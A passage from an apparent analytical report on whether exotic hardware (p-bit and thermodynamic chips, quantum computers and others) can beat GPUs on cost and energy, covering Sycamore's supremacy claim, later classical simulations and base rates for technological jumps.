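| Included in the comparison | Advantage over an H100 |
|---|---|
| Layers that run on Z1 | 468–4,680× |
| The same, plus most work on a companion FPGA | 14–139× |
| The same, plus the final layer on an H100 in both cases | about 1.4× |

The first two rows are Extropic's estimates, with the H100 running at 100% and 10% of its peak respectively, and they exclude the energy of moving data between Z1 and the FPGA. The last row is a calculation. The final layer scores every token in the vocabulary. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and a width of 512, it has 25.7 million weights, more than twice as many as a conventional equivalent of the rest of the model. By Amdahl's law, the whole model would be only 1.45 times as efficient even if everything else used no energy. In a network the size of GPT-2's largest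 version, the final layer would hold about 5% of the weights, which raises the limit to about 19 times.

The comparison has other biases, in both directions. Extropic labels its H100 figure as 32-bit, but the figure matches the chip's peak 8-bit efficiency with half the weights zero, which is much higher and so favours the GPU. The H100 also runs the dense version of the network, which has up to 128 times as many multiplications per layer as the sparse one, and this disadvantages the GPU. A smaller dense network might predict text as well as the sparse one and use less energy on the GPU.

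To close the gap, Extropic is counting on chips designed for these models, hybrids with conventional processors, and what it calls a "great algorithmic migration". It has released programming tools and offers a simulator. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) describes the company's compiler, which translates general programs that use randomness into networks of p-bits, but all the demonstrations ran in software.

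### Normal Computing and linear algebra

Normal Computing, a New York company, began with a more familiar kind of mathematics, linear algebra. A spring of stiffness a, pulled with force b, comes to rest at x = b/a, the solution to ax = b. Thermal noise makes the position fluctuate around that value with a variance of kT/a, so dividing the variance by kT gives 1/a.

The same method works for many coupled oscillators, which can be electrical circuits instead of springs. If a matrix A describes their stiffnesses and couplings, and a vector b describes the constant forces on them, their average positions solve Ax = b, and how pairs of positions vary together gives the inverse of A. A must be symmetric and give the system a single stable resting point.

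The speedup comes from all the oscillators moving at once. Aifer, Donatella and colleagues (2023) proved in *Thermodynamic Linear Algebra* that, under certain assumptions, the speedup over digital methods grows in proportion to the dimension of the matrix. Going from 8 dimensions to 8,000 would make the speedup 1,000 times larger, but the machine could need millions of adjustable couplings instead of dozens.

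Reading out a thermodynamic computer's answer requires averaging many samples. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes a circuit board with eight coupled cells that inverted small matrices. With 10,000 independent samples, sampling error alone would be about 1%, and reducing it to 0.1% would take a million samples. Each extra bit of precision quadruples the sampling time. If the extra bit barely changes the digital computer's time, keeping the same speedup would take a matrix with about four times the dimension.

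The company's first chip, CN101, is a digital chip that runs random processes. Coles (2026) reports in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* that one chip generated handwritten digits and that six chips together generated CIFAR-10 images, with a pixel error of about 0.06 compared with ordinary arithmetic. The chips needed 62 times fewer cycles when they worked on all the layers together than when they ran them one after another. Coles gives no energy figure or GPU comparison, although the company's website advertises a 1,000-fold cut in AI energy use.

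Normal Computing had scheduled a second chip, CN201, for 2026, but its list of news up to 3 December contains no announcement of one. The company now focuses on language models, which it plans to run with analog computing inside memory.

### Two developments that both have to happen

Coles criticises p-bits because users would have to train new models to suit the hardware. A forecast for Extropic's approach therefore depends on whether the chips deliver the gain and whether researchers develop AI methods that suit them and compete with the best conventional ones. Quantum computers also need algorithms suited to them, but these already exist for some important problems.

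Such methods could plausibly exist. *A full-stack view of probabilistic computing with p-bits* (2023) argues that researchers favour some machine-learning models because they run well on conventional processors, even when other models are more powerful. If so, researchers may have neglected good methods for p-bits. AI could also speed up the search, and Extropic used AI agents to explore designs for Z1T. But neglected methods can also be poor ones, and Extropic's own experiments suggest that dense networks learn more per operation than sparse ones.

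Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance of affordable chips that are 100 times as energy-efficient on suitable tasks by 2040, and a 25% chance that developers adopt competitive methods for them if they exist. The chance of both is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%.

The second probability must be conditional on the first, because researchers have more reason to develop methods for chips they can buy. If the chance of suitable methods were only 5% without good chips, the overall chance of suitable methods would be 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 13%. Multiplying 40% by 13% would give about 5%, roughly half the correct 10%.

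The change of method also affects how many operations a job takes. If a sparse model needs ten times as many, a chip that makes each operation 100 times cheaper makes the job only ten times cheaper. A forecaster therefore can't put the new chip's cost per operation directly into a trend based on GPUs.

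## Quantum computers

A quantum computer, like a network of p-bits, needs its own algorithms. For a few kinds of problem, researchers have found quantum algorithms that take far fewer steps than any known method for an ordinary ("classical") computer. For most work they have found no such algorithm, and each quantum step is much slower than a classical one. The speedup therefore depends on the algorithm, so a price forecast could not use a single figure for it.

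### How interference saves steps

A qubit is a physical system with two states that stand for 0 and 1, such as two energy levels of an ion. Until someone measures it, it has an amplitude for each state. Amplitudes can be negative, and the square of an amplitude's size is the probability of measuring the corresponding state. A group of n qubits has one amplitude for every string of n bits, so 53 qubits have 2^53 amplitudes, or about 9 × 10^15.

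One operation can change all these amplitudes together, but a measurement returns only one string, so the common description of a quantum computer as trying every answer at once is incomplete. An algorithm saves steps only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, an effect that physicists call interference.

Grover's search algorithm shows how this works. Suppose one of four items is correct and a circuit can recognise it:

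| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 (correct) | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amplitudes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The circuit flips the sign of the correct item | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each amplitude a becomes 2 × average − a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average in the second row is 0.25, so the last step cancels the three wrong answers exactly. A measurement then gives item 3 after one check, while a classical search needs 2.25 checks on average. With a million items, Grover's algorithm needs about 785 rounds and a classical search about 500,000 checks.

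Other problems gain much more, or almost nothing:

| Problem | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number with n digits | Faster growth than any fixed power of n, by the best known methods | About n³ | Exponential, as people loosely call it |
| Finding one item among N | About N/2 | About 0.8 × √N | Quadratic |
| Deciding whether a list of N bits has an odd number of 1s | N | At least N/2 | At most twofold |

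Shor's algorithm gives quantum computers an exponential speedup in factoring large numbers, which threatens widely used encryption. Quantum computers also have an exponential speedup in simulating molecules and materials, because these obey quantum mechanics themselves.

### The break-even for a quadratic speedup

Suppose a job takes N steps on a classical chip and √N on a quantum computer. A quantum step takes t_q = 10^-5 seconds. The classical chip works on many steps in parallel and finishes 10^15 a second, so its effective step time t_c is 10^-15 seconds. The quantum computer is faster when

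√N × t_q < N × t_c, or √N > t_q/t_c = 10^10

N must therefore exceed 10^20. At that size, the quantum computer takes 10^10 × 10^-5 = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, the same time as the chip. To finish ten times sooner than the chip, it must be running a problem that takes it 12 days.

The break-even time is t_q²/t_c, so it depends heavily on the speed of a quantum step:

| Quantum step | Classical chips | Break-even time |
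|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 s | 1 | 32 years |
| 10^-5 s | 1 | 28 hours |
| 10^-5 s | 1,000 | 3.2 years |
| 10^-7 s | 1 | 10 seconds |
| 10^-7 s | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |

These figures assume that checking a candidate answer takes one step. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) analyzed the case where checking requires arithmetic. They compared one classical chip the size of Nvidia's A100 with a hypothetical future quantum computer that has 10,000 error-corrected qubits and takes 10 microseconds per operation.

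Error correction greatly increases the hardware a quantum computer needs for arithmetic. Physical qubits fail too often for long calculations, so engineers spread the information in one logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly measure checks that reveal errors without revealing the data. At the code size Hoefler and colleagues chose, a logical qubit takes 1,922 physical qubits, so their machine would need about 19 million. Some operations also use up specially prepared quantum states, and preparing them takes most of the space. A 16-bit multiplier would occupy about 470 logical qubits and do 500 multiplications a second. The machine would have room for 21 multipliers, which together would do 10,500 multiplications a second, while a special-purpose classical chip could do 550 trillion.

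Hoefler and colleagues calculate that a quadratic speedup breaks even after about two months if each check takes one 16-bit multiplication, and after about ten years if it takes one 32-bit integer multiplication. To break even within 10^6 seconds (12 days), a check could use at most 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication, which rules out any real problem. With a cubic speedup, where N quantum steps replace N³ classical ones, a check could use up to 45,800 16-bit multiplications within the same time limit. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that a practical advantage needs at least a cubic or quartic speedup.

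Quantum computers are also limited by how slowly they take in data. The hypothetical machine reads 1 gigabit a second, a ten-thousandth of the classical chip's rate, so a classical computer would finish searching a large database long before the quantum one had loaded it. This restricts quantum computers to problems with little data and a great deal of computation, and Hoefler and colleagues consider those in chemistry and materials science the most promising.

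Newer classical hardware barely changes these results. Half of an H100's 10^15 operations a second are multiplications, which is close to the rate Hoefler and colleagues assumed for a special-purpose chip. Logical qubits may need far fewer physical ones. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, expects 100 logical qubits to take 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits, or 10 to 100 each, although at a higher error rate than Hoefler and colleagues required. But he expects the machines that reach that stage to use trapped ions or neutral atoms, which run more slowly than superconducting qubits. Slower steps lengthen the break-even time in two ways, because each step takes longer and the quantum computer needs more steps to overtake the classical one.

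Hoefler and colleagues write that their conclusions would survive advances of several orders of magnitude in quantum technology. Their formula doesn't fully support this for quadratic speedups. A quantum machine 100 times as fast would raise the limit from 0.2 multiplications per check to about 2,000, enough for some real problems. The stronger objection to quantum search is that the same work can easily be divided among classical chips. Against 10,000 GPUs, which would cost some $300 million at H100 prices, the faster machine's limit falls back to 0.2.

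### Google's 10,000 years

In October 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit Sycamore processor had needed 200 seconds for a task that would take a leading supercomputer about 10,000 years. The paper, *Quantum Supremacy using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* (2019), called this quantum supremacy. Many researchers now prefer the term quantum advantage.

The task was random circuit sampling. The processor applies a random sequence of operations and measures the qubits, and interference makes some bit strings more likely than others. A classical computer then calculates the ideal probability of each measured string. For n qubits, the score is 2^n times the average of these probabilities, minus 1, so perfect sampling scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. Sycamore scored about 0.002, roughly what it would get if one run in 450 were perfect and the rest returned random strings.

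Google's team measured the 200 seconds but forecast the 10,000 years by estimating how long a program would run. *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) describes how the team made such estimates. For an easier circuit with 14 layers of operations, it ran 128 of the 524,288 parts of the calculation on the Summit supercomputer and scaled up the running time to estimate 68 days for the whole calculation. That program was impractical for the full 20 layers, so the team used another method, which it estimated would take 5,000 years on a million processor cores to reach a score of 0.001. The time is proportional to the score, so matching Sycamore's score would take about 11,000 years.

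The team ruled out the most direct method, storing every amplitude, because 2^53 amplitudes at 8 bytes each take up 72 petabytes, about 30 times Summit's working memory. Within days, Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues at IBM (2019), in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, proposed keeping the amplitudes on disk. They estimated that the calculation would take two and a half days on Summit but never ran it, so their figure was also a forecast. By their estimate, Sycamore was about a thousand times faster than Summit, rather than over a billion times.

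The first group to complete the task on classical hardware needed about 15 hours on 512 GPUs, as Pan, Chen and Zhang reported in *Solving the sampling problem of the Sycamore quantum circuits* (2021). Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, then beat the processor's time:

| | Time | Samples | Hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore | 200 s | 1 million | 53 qubits | Measured |
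| Google's classical estimate, 2019 | 10,000 years | 1 million | Supercomputer | Extrapolated |
| IBM's estimate, 2019 | 2.5 days | All amplitudes | Summit with disks | Estimated |
| Pan, Chen and Zhang, 2021 | 15 hours | 1 million | 512 GPUs | Measured |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 86 s | 3 million | 1,432 A100 GPUs | Measured |

Sycamore would take 600 seconds to produce 3 million samples. Zhao and colleagues say they also used less energy than Sycamore, but by their own figures the GPUs used 13.7 kilowatt-hours, while Sycamore, which has to stay near absolute zero, used 4.3 kilowatt-hours for its cooling water. They also exploited a weakness in the score by generating about a thousand times as many strings as they needed and keeping the likeliest. The true fidelity of their simulation, meaning how closely its quantum state matched the ideal one, was about a tenth of Sycamore's. Matching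 Sycamore's fidelity would have taken them roughly 15 minutes.

Better algorithms account for nearly all of the change since 2019. The calculation by Zhao and colleagues took about 5.5 × 10^17 operations. Summit could have done that many in less than a minute at the speeds it reached in Google's tests, if the new method had run as efficiently as those tests did.

Brooks Foxen, a member of Google's team, told UC Santa Barbara in 2019 that better hardware and algorithms would probably reduce the estimated time for a classical computer, but that the lead was large enough to claim the achievement. The estimate covered only the classical methods the team knew, and nobody can prove how fast the best undiscovered algorithm is. *Experimentally Testable Quantum Advantage in Shallow Circuits* (2026) makes the same point about all sampling experiments, and its proof applies only to classical circuits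 of limited depth.

The part of Google's claim about Sycamore's own performance held up. Google had to infer Sycamore's score on the hardest circuits from its scores on easier ones. Later classical simulations calculated it directly, and Hangleiter reports that the two values agree within the margin of error.

### Advantage claims since 2025

Larger processors have since repeated the sampling experiment, and Hangleiter reports that classical computers have matched only the 2019 experiment. A Chinese machine ran 83 qubits through 32 layers in 2025. In 2026 the company Quantinuum used 98 trapped-ion qubits, each of which can interact with any other. Its experiments reach fidelities of around 10%, compared with about 0.1% for the superconducting ones. Simulation gets harder in direct proportion to fidelity, because a classical program has to compute a larger fraction of the circuit to match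 it.

Hangleiter concludes that quantum advantage is real, although fewer than half of the researchers he informally polled agreed. His case rests partly on years of failed attempts to simulate the later experiments. Those failures are better evidence than a single team's estimate, but his conclusion still depends on nobody finding a much better simulation algorithm. He acknowledges that the task the experiments perform is almost useless.

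A sampling experiment that is too hard to simulate is also too hard to check directly. Google addressed this in 2025 by measuring a physical quantity, the out-of-time-order correlator, instead of sampling random strings. Another quantum computer can measure the same quantity to check the result. This guards against errors in the quantum computation but doesn't rule out a faster classical method.

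*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), from IBM and the University of Chicago, describes a way to check how accurately a quantum processor runs a circuit that is hard to simulate. The team started with a circuit that classical computers simulate easily, so they could measure the processor's accuracy. They used twelve extra qubits to detect errors and discarded any run with a detected error, keeping about one run in 2,600. They then inserted 314 T gates, operations that make simulation hard, where they would not disturb the checks. The accuracy measured on the easy circuit therefore carried over to the hard one, with a fidelity of at least 0.349.

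On 30 July, IBM (2026) announced a 70-qubit doped Clifford sampling experiment, which finished in about 15 minutes, as a demonstration of quantum advantage. In August, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) reported a classical simulation of it that used about 159 GPU-hours. To block this method of simulation, the experimenters rearranged the qubits from a line into a ring, and they posted a 64-qubit circuit with 314 T gates. In November, *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reported a classical simulation that matched the new experiment. Eight H200 GPUs took 864 seconds, compared with 870 for IBM's processor, and reached a fidelity of at least 0.908.

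The same eight GPUs also sampled an earlier 70-qubit circuit in 1,265 seconds, compared with 1,950 seconds for the processor. The experimenters had estimated classical times of up to 10^25 seconds, so their estimate was off by far more than Google's.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to the checks. T gates can go only where the checks would miss an error, and good checks leave few such places early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates is in the first 50 of 73 layers, and late T gates add little to the computation needed to simulate the circuit. Future designs might avoid this problem, because Qiu and colleagues found that checks do not always make a circuit easy to simulate.

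Rivals could respond so quickly because IBM's team had posted its circuits and samples on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site that compares quantum and classical results on the same problems. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025), to which IBM staff contributed, had recommended shared benchmarks, published data and open leaderboards like this one. When a claim is open to public testing, the time it has survived is evidence for it, though not proof that it will last. IBM (2026) says that a materials simulation designed by the company Algorithmiq still competes with the best classical methods eight months after it went on the tracker.

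### Error-corrected machines in late 2026

IBM described its 70 data qubits as logical qubits, but the experiment discarded runs in which it detected errors, whereas full error correction repairs the errors and continues the run. The share of runs without errors shrinks exponentially as circuits grow, and Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that discarding runs can't scale indefinitely.

In November, Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran two algorithms on error-corrected qubits. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the largest trial encoded 12 logical qubits in 97 physical ones, but the researchers did not establish fault tolerance for the whole computation. A fault-tolerant machine corrects errors faster than its operations, including the corrections, create them.

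| Stage | Logical qubits | Logical operations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum and JPMorganChase | 12 | Not comparable | Run in 2026 |
| Next generation, according to Hangleiter | 100 | Up to 1 million | In development |
| Breaking common encryption | Thousands | Billions | Estimated |
| Machine imagined by Hoefler and colleagues | 10,000 | 10^5 steps a second on each qubit | Assumed |

Error rates are falling quickly. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reports a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. Hangleiter's 100-qubit stage needs a failure rate of about one in a million. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, quoted by Rojas (2026) in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, said a scaled-up version could reach useful reliability with "less than a million physical qubits".

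IBM plans to increase the number of two-qubit operations its machines can run per circuit from 7,500 at the end of 2026 to 15,000 in 2028, according to I-Connect007's *IBM Introduces Next-Generation Quantum Processors and Breakthrough Software for Fault-Tolerant Computing*. It aims to have a fault-tolerant machine in 2029, as Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM’s quantum breakthrough arrives at CES 2026* reports. In *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation*, Menssen and colleagues (2026) expect the first practical advantages at a million to a billion operations and broad advantages, including in chemistry, at a billion to a trillion. The first practical advantages would therefore require at least 60 times as many operations as IBM's 2028 target.

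### Neural networks

None of these experiments makes it cheaper to train or run a neural network. Hoefler and colleagues consider many quantum approaches to training likely dead ends because they offer only quadratic speedups.

One of the two algorithms that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran solves systems of linear equations and can be exponentially faster than classical methods. The advantage disappears if the machine has to load the matrix from stored data, such as a trained network's weights, or read out the whole solution.

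Better classical algorithms have also eliminated some apparent exponential quantum speedups in machine learning. A quantum algorithm for recommendation systems seemed exponentially faster than any classical one until 2018, when Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that scaled nearly as well. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The vast world of quantum advantage*, consider the evidence for the speedup from Shor's algorithm much stronger, because long efforts to find a fast classical factoring algorithm have failed.

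Running an existing language model on a quantum computer would be far slower than running it on a GPU. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model does about 8 billion multiplications per token. For each token, the hypothetical quantum computer described by Hoefler and colleagues would need about two minutes to load the weights and nine days to do the multiplications. An H100 GPU reads the same weights in about 5 milliseconds and can do the arithmetic in that time.

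## Why early speedup estimates miss, compared across the cases

All seven technologies had large speedup estimates, but few of those estimates have been properly tested. The table pairs a prominent forecast for each technology with the closest later measurement. An empty cell means nobody has measured anything comparable.

| Technology | Forecast | Compared with | Level and task | Measured since | Status |
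|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting logic | IBM, 1980: 3–6× the speed | Bipolar silicon, projected 15 years ahead | Chip; general logic at equal power | | Untested; IBM cancelled the programme in 1983 |
| Carbon nanotubes with stacked memory | N3XT, 2015: 1,000× the energy efficiency | Conventional systems | Simulated machine; data-heavy programs | 4× the throughput of a silicon version of the same area (2025) | No date set |
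| Analog computing in memory | Gokmen and Vlasov, 2016: 30,000× the speed | 12-core processor | Simulated chip; training | | No date set |
| Optical processors | Anderson and colleagues, 2023: 140–8,500× the energy efficiency | Nvidia A100 | Calculated machine; running language models | | Not yet due |
| Reversible computing | Vaire, reported in 2025: almost 4,000× the energy efficiency | Conventional chips | Planned AI processor | 1.41× for one adder (2025) | Not yet due |
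| Thermodynamic computing | Jelinčič and colleagues, 2025: 10,000× the energy efficiency | Nvidia A100 | Partly modelled machine; small black-and-white images | | Not yet due |
| Quantum computing | Google, 2019: 200 seconds against 10,000 years | Supercomputer | Whole machine; random circuit sampling | GPUs took 86 seconds for three times as many samples (2024) | Failed |

Only Google's speed forecast has clearly failed. Its quantum processor did finish in 200 seconds, but its estimate for classical computers was wrong. Plans with deadlines have done worse. Nobody had built the NSA panel's superconducting processor by 2010, and DARPA's nanotube programme passed its planned end date without testing its goal of a fiftyfold gain.

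The 1.41-fold gain came from Ice River, Vaire's first test chip, and a small early result like that does not refute a long-range forecast. But some forecasts use a mistaken comparison, which can be seen long before anyone builds the machine.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The choice of comparison chip can inflate an estimated gain. Gokmen and Vlasov's 30,000-fold lead over a general-purpose processor falls to 4,900-fold against a GPU. Imec compared its superconducting logic with a generation of silicon that AI chips had already used for four years. Differences in precision can also inflate the estimate. Anderson and colleagues' highest figures come from comparing 4-bit optical arithmetic with 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU.

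The choice of task can inflate a new machine's estimated speedup just as much. N3XT's simulated gain on a language model fell by four-fifths when the model handled 16 inputs at once. Google's random circuits have almost no practical use, and Lightelligence tested its optical processor on a problem that GPUs cannot speed up by working in parallel. Researchers have good reason to start with a favourable task, since it shows whether the device works at all, but it is a mistake to apply the resulting speedup to other work.

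Gains also shrink between the device and the machine. The estimated efficiency of a system built from IBM's analog speech chips was about a third that of a single tile. Record-setting devices can be even further from a useful computer. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin describes a University of Arizona optical switch a million times faster than a transistor, but points out that a chip can hold far fewer of these switches than transistors.

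Silicon keeps improving while competing hardware is in development. General Electric had a working memory circuit made of cryotrons, an early superconducting switch, by 1961. According to Mody, it was at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits of the time, yet the company gave up within about a year because silicon looked easier to mass-produce. At recent rates, silicon would catch up with a 19-fold lead in energy efficiency or a 54-fold lead in price-performance if a competitor took ten years to develop. Sycamore lost its lead faster, mostly because researchers found better classical algorithms.

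Most estimates leave out manufacturing. Physics Today's *Production of carbon nanotube microprocessors gets scaled up* puts the potential energy advantage of nanotube transistors at nearly a factor of ten, but explains that variation in production had held back larger processors after the 178-transistor computer of 2013. Suppose a single bad transistor ruins a chip. By a rough calculation, half of all 178-transistor chips will work if about one transistor in 260 is bad, but for an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the rate would have to be about one in 115 billion. Real chips have spare parts that can replace some faulty ones, but a small working prototype is still little evidence of how many large chips would work.

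Better devices can appear long before factories can make them. Physics Today's *Carbon nanotube transistors are scaled down to record size* (2017) reports a transistor 40 nanometres long, less than half the size of the smallest silicon equivalent. SkyWater's 2025 nanotube chip still used a 90/130-nanometre process. Shulaker told MIT that moving from the laboratory to a factory is something researchers "don't often get a chance to do".

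Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies that became much cheaper or better before anyone produced them commercially. New materials, process changes and smaller features drove the gains. Rapid laboratory progress can therefore continue for years without making it any easier to predict when a product will arrive.

New hardware also needs software and customers. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two or three years, and cites a rule of thumb that the chip pays off only if it is used for more than three years. A p-bit chip needs new AI models before it has many uses, while a chip with a model's weights hardwired into it needs that model to stay popular.

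### From 1,000-fold to single digits

Several of these errors could combine in one estimate. Suppose a company announces an arithmetic core that uses a thousandth of the energy of a silicon chip. The core works at 8 bits and the silicon chip at 16, which accounts for a factor of two of the claimed advantage. The silicon chip is four years old and the product will take another six years, so silicon will have had ten years of progress at 34% a year by the time the product is ready.

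The original silicon machine used 10% of its energy for work that the new core cannot do. The new machine also needs converters, which use energy equal to another 5% of a silicon machine's total. For simplicity, we assume the conventional parts and the converters improve as fast as the rest of silicon.

| After allowing for | Calculation | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1,000× |
| Equal precision | 1,000 / 2 | 500× |
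| Ten years of silicon progress | 500 / 1.34^10 | 27× |
| Work the core cannot do | 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/27) | 7.5× |
| Converters | 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/27 + 0.05) | 5.4× |

If energy is a tenth of total cost and the hardware costs the same per operation, this machine lowers the cost per operation by a factor of only 1.09.

The discounts do not simply multiply. If the core had kept its full thousandfold lead, the machine's gain would have risen only from 5.4-fold to 6.6-fold, because the converters and other conventional parts would have used nearly all the energy. In this example, a forecaster would learn more by checking the 5% and 10% figures than by arguing over whether the core is 27 or 1,000 times better.

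### Different obstacles need different discounts

In a superconducting machine, even a large helium cooling plant reduces the chip's energy saving by a factor of about 250 on any task, so the 5% correction for converters would be wrong there. For an analog or optical machine, the right correction depends on the size of the matrix and the precision.

The gain from a reversible chip depends heavily on the price of hardware, and the gain from p-bits and quantum computers depends heavily on the algorithm. Nanotube transistors need neither refrigeration nor converters, but factories have to make billions of good ones.

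Splitting Infinity also assesses the technologies separately and considers optics the most promising, with reservations. Optical parts are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors, but a single channel might carry 100 times as much information by using many wavelengths. A forecast that discounts optics only for the size of its parts would leave out this possible offset.

Because of these differences, an average of past shortfalls would be a poor guide to the next proposal. Google's classical estimate was wrong by a factor of billions, while IBM's superconducting estimate was modest and may have been right. Neither figure helps predict how much energy an optical processor's converters will use.

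### Forecasts that underestimated silicon

People have also been too pessimistic about conventional chips. In 2021, the blog post *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* argued that computing for AI had more room to grow than warnings from the industry implied. Its author later graded these arguments in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, with mixed results.

The warnings were partly right about transistors. TSMC's 3-nanometre generation raised the density of the densest chips by only about 35%. SRAM, the fast memory on a processor, did not shrink between two successive processes. The industry's roadmap delayed an 8-nanometre half-pitch (half the spacing between parallel wires) from 2028 to 2033. But AI chips improved so quickly, largely through circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, that the author could no longer isolate the effect of smaller transistors.

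A commenter on the original post, jacob_cannell, gave a 65% chance that operations per joule would rise about tenfold by 2028 and a 10% chance that they would rise a hundredfold. The post's author expected less. The review puts the increase so far at about 2.9-fold and projects roughly eightfold by 2028 at the same pace. That would be slightly below the tenfold forecast.

In a more pessimistic scenario in Constantin's 2023 essay, memory bandwidth kept growing slowly and nobody found a way around that limit. The computation used to train AI could then grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which Constantin compared to "getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but a model's name is a loose measure of its computation. Constantin also listed possible ways around the limit, including stacked memory and algorithms that read memory less often.

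The same essay cites figures in which transistor costs stopped falling in 2011. But AI chips gave about 37 times as much computing per dollar in 2025 as in 2016, not counting the further gain from lower precision. A forecast of computing prices based on transistor prices would have missed both gains.

GPUs are the clearest example of an unexpected gain. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. According to Hooker, a paper published a year later described solving the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Engineers had designed GPUs for graphics and video games, so their value for neural networks was a lucky accident.

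### Which cases people remember

A list of exotic technologies leaves out the ones that succeeded, because people stop calling them exotic. Stacked memory is now a standard part of AI chips, and CMOS replaced the bipolar transistors in IBM's mainframes. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an analysis of how often technologies make sudden jumps, notes that the type of transistor used in CMOS was worse than the bipolar type in its first years but proved much easier to shrink. A comparison made in those years could have ranked CMOS below bipolar.

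Memories of failed projects also change, and IBM's critics now have a reputation for more certainty than they had at the time. Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist, later became known as a sceptic of every proposed rival to the transistor, but Mody found that in 1975 Keyes had called superconducting devices "the most likely candidate" for much larger and faster computers.

Selection also works in the other direction, because the largest estimates attract the most attention. Gokmen and Vlasov published three designs, but only the one with the largest gain became well known. Suppose 13 devices are equally good and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, as likely too high as too low. The device with the highest estimate will look about three times as good as it is. A forecaster comparing untested devices should therefore lower the top estimate, even if nobody has exaggerated.

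### How often technologies jump

A forecaster can get a starting probability from other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, chess programs and explosives. It measured each advance by how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivered at once. In 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, it found a jump that was worth at least 100 years of progress and clearly broke a well-established trend.

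That percentage is too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started instead with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged, mostly from the Wikipedia articles, that 12 of them (24%) had made a big jump, and guessed that four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. For technologies that ever jump, the estimated chance was about 1% a year. Combined with those shares, this gives a technology a 4% chance of a big jump over 20 years and a 1.5% chance of one that passes the stricter test.

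These rates should be applied to computing with care because its trend is so steep. At 49% a year, a thousandfold gain in price-performance is only 17 years of progress, far below the threshold for a large jump. A hundred years of progress would be a gain of about 10^17. The rates for large jumps are therefore weak evidence about whether a new machine could suddenly make computing 100 or 1,000 times cheaper.

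According to AI Impacts, a new material in 1987 raised the record temperature for superconductivity by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Almost four decades later, the leading superconducting logic projects still use niobium compounds at around 4 kelvin. AI Impacts also found that nuclear weapons increased the energy per weight of explosive by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of earlier progress, but it found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

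A new technology can also replace an old one without a sudden jump in performance. Transatlantic cables changed from copper to optical fibre in the 1980s, yet AI Impacts found no jump in their total bandwidth equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. If the same happened in computing, the new hardware might only continue the existing cost trend, which could still be very valuable if progress in silicon would otherwise have stalled.

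### How old technology forecasts scored

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy only a little, and expertise in the specific field did not improve it.

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. A panel convened for Albright (2002), *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the share at about 45% and argues that Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90 to 95%. However, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, which Albright attributed to the steady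 trends that costs and capabilities in those fields were already following in 1967. This supports extending silicon's trend for some years, but it doesn't help much in forecasting the gains from a machine that has no trend yet.

Technology forecasts score lower when they are judged strictly on timing. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as correct only if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, or six years for a 20-year forecast. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years met this standard, but only 14% of longer ones did. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

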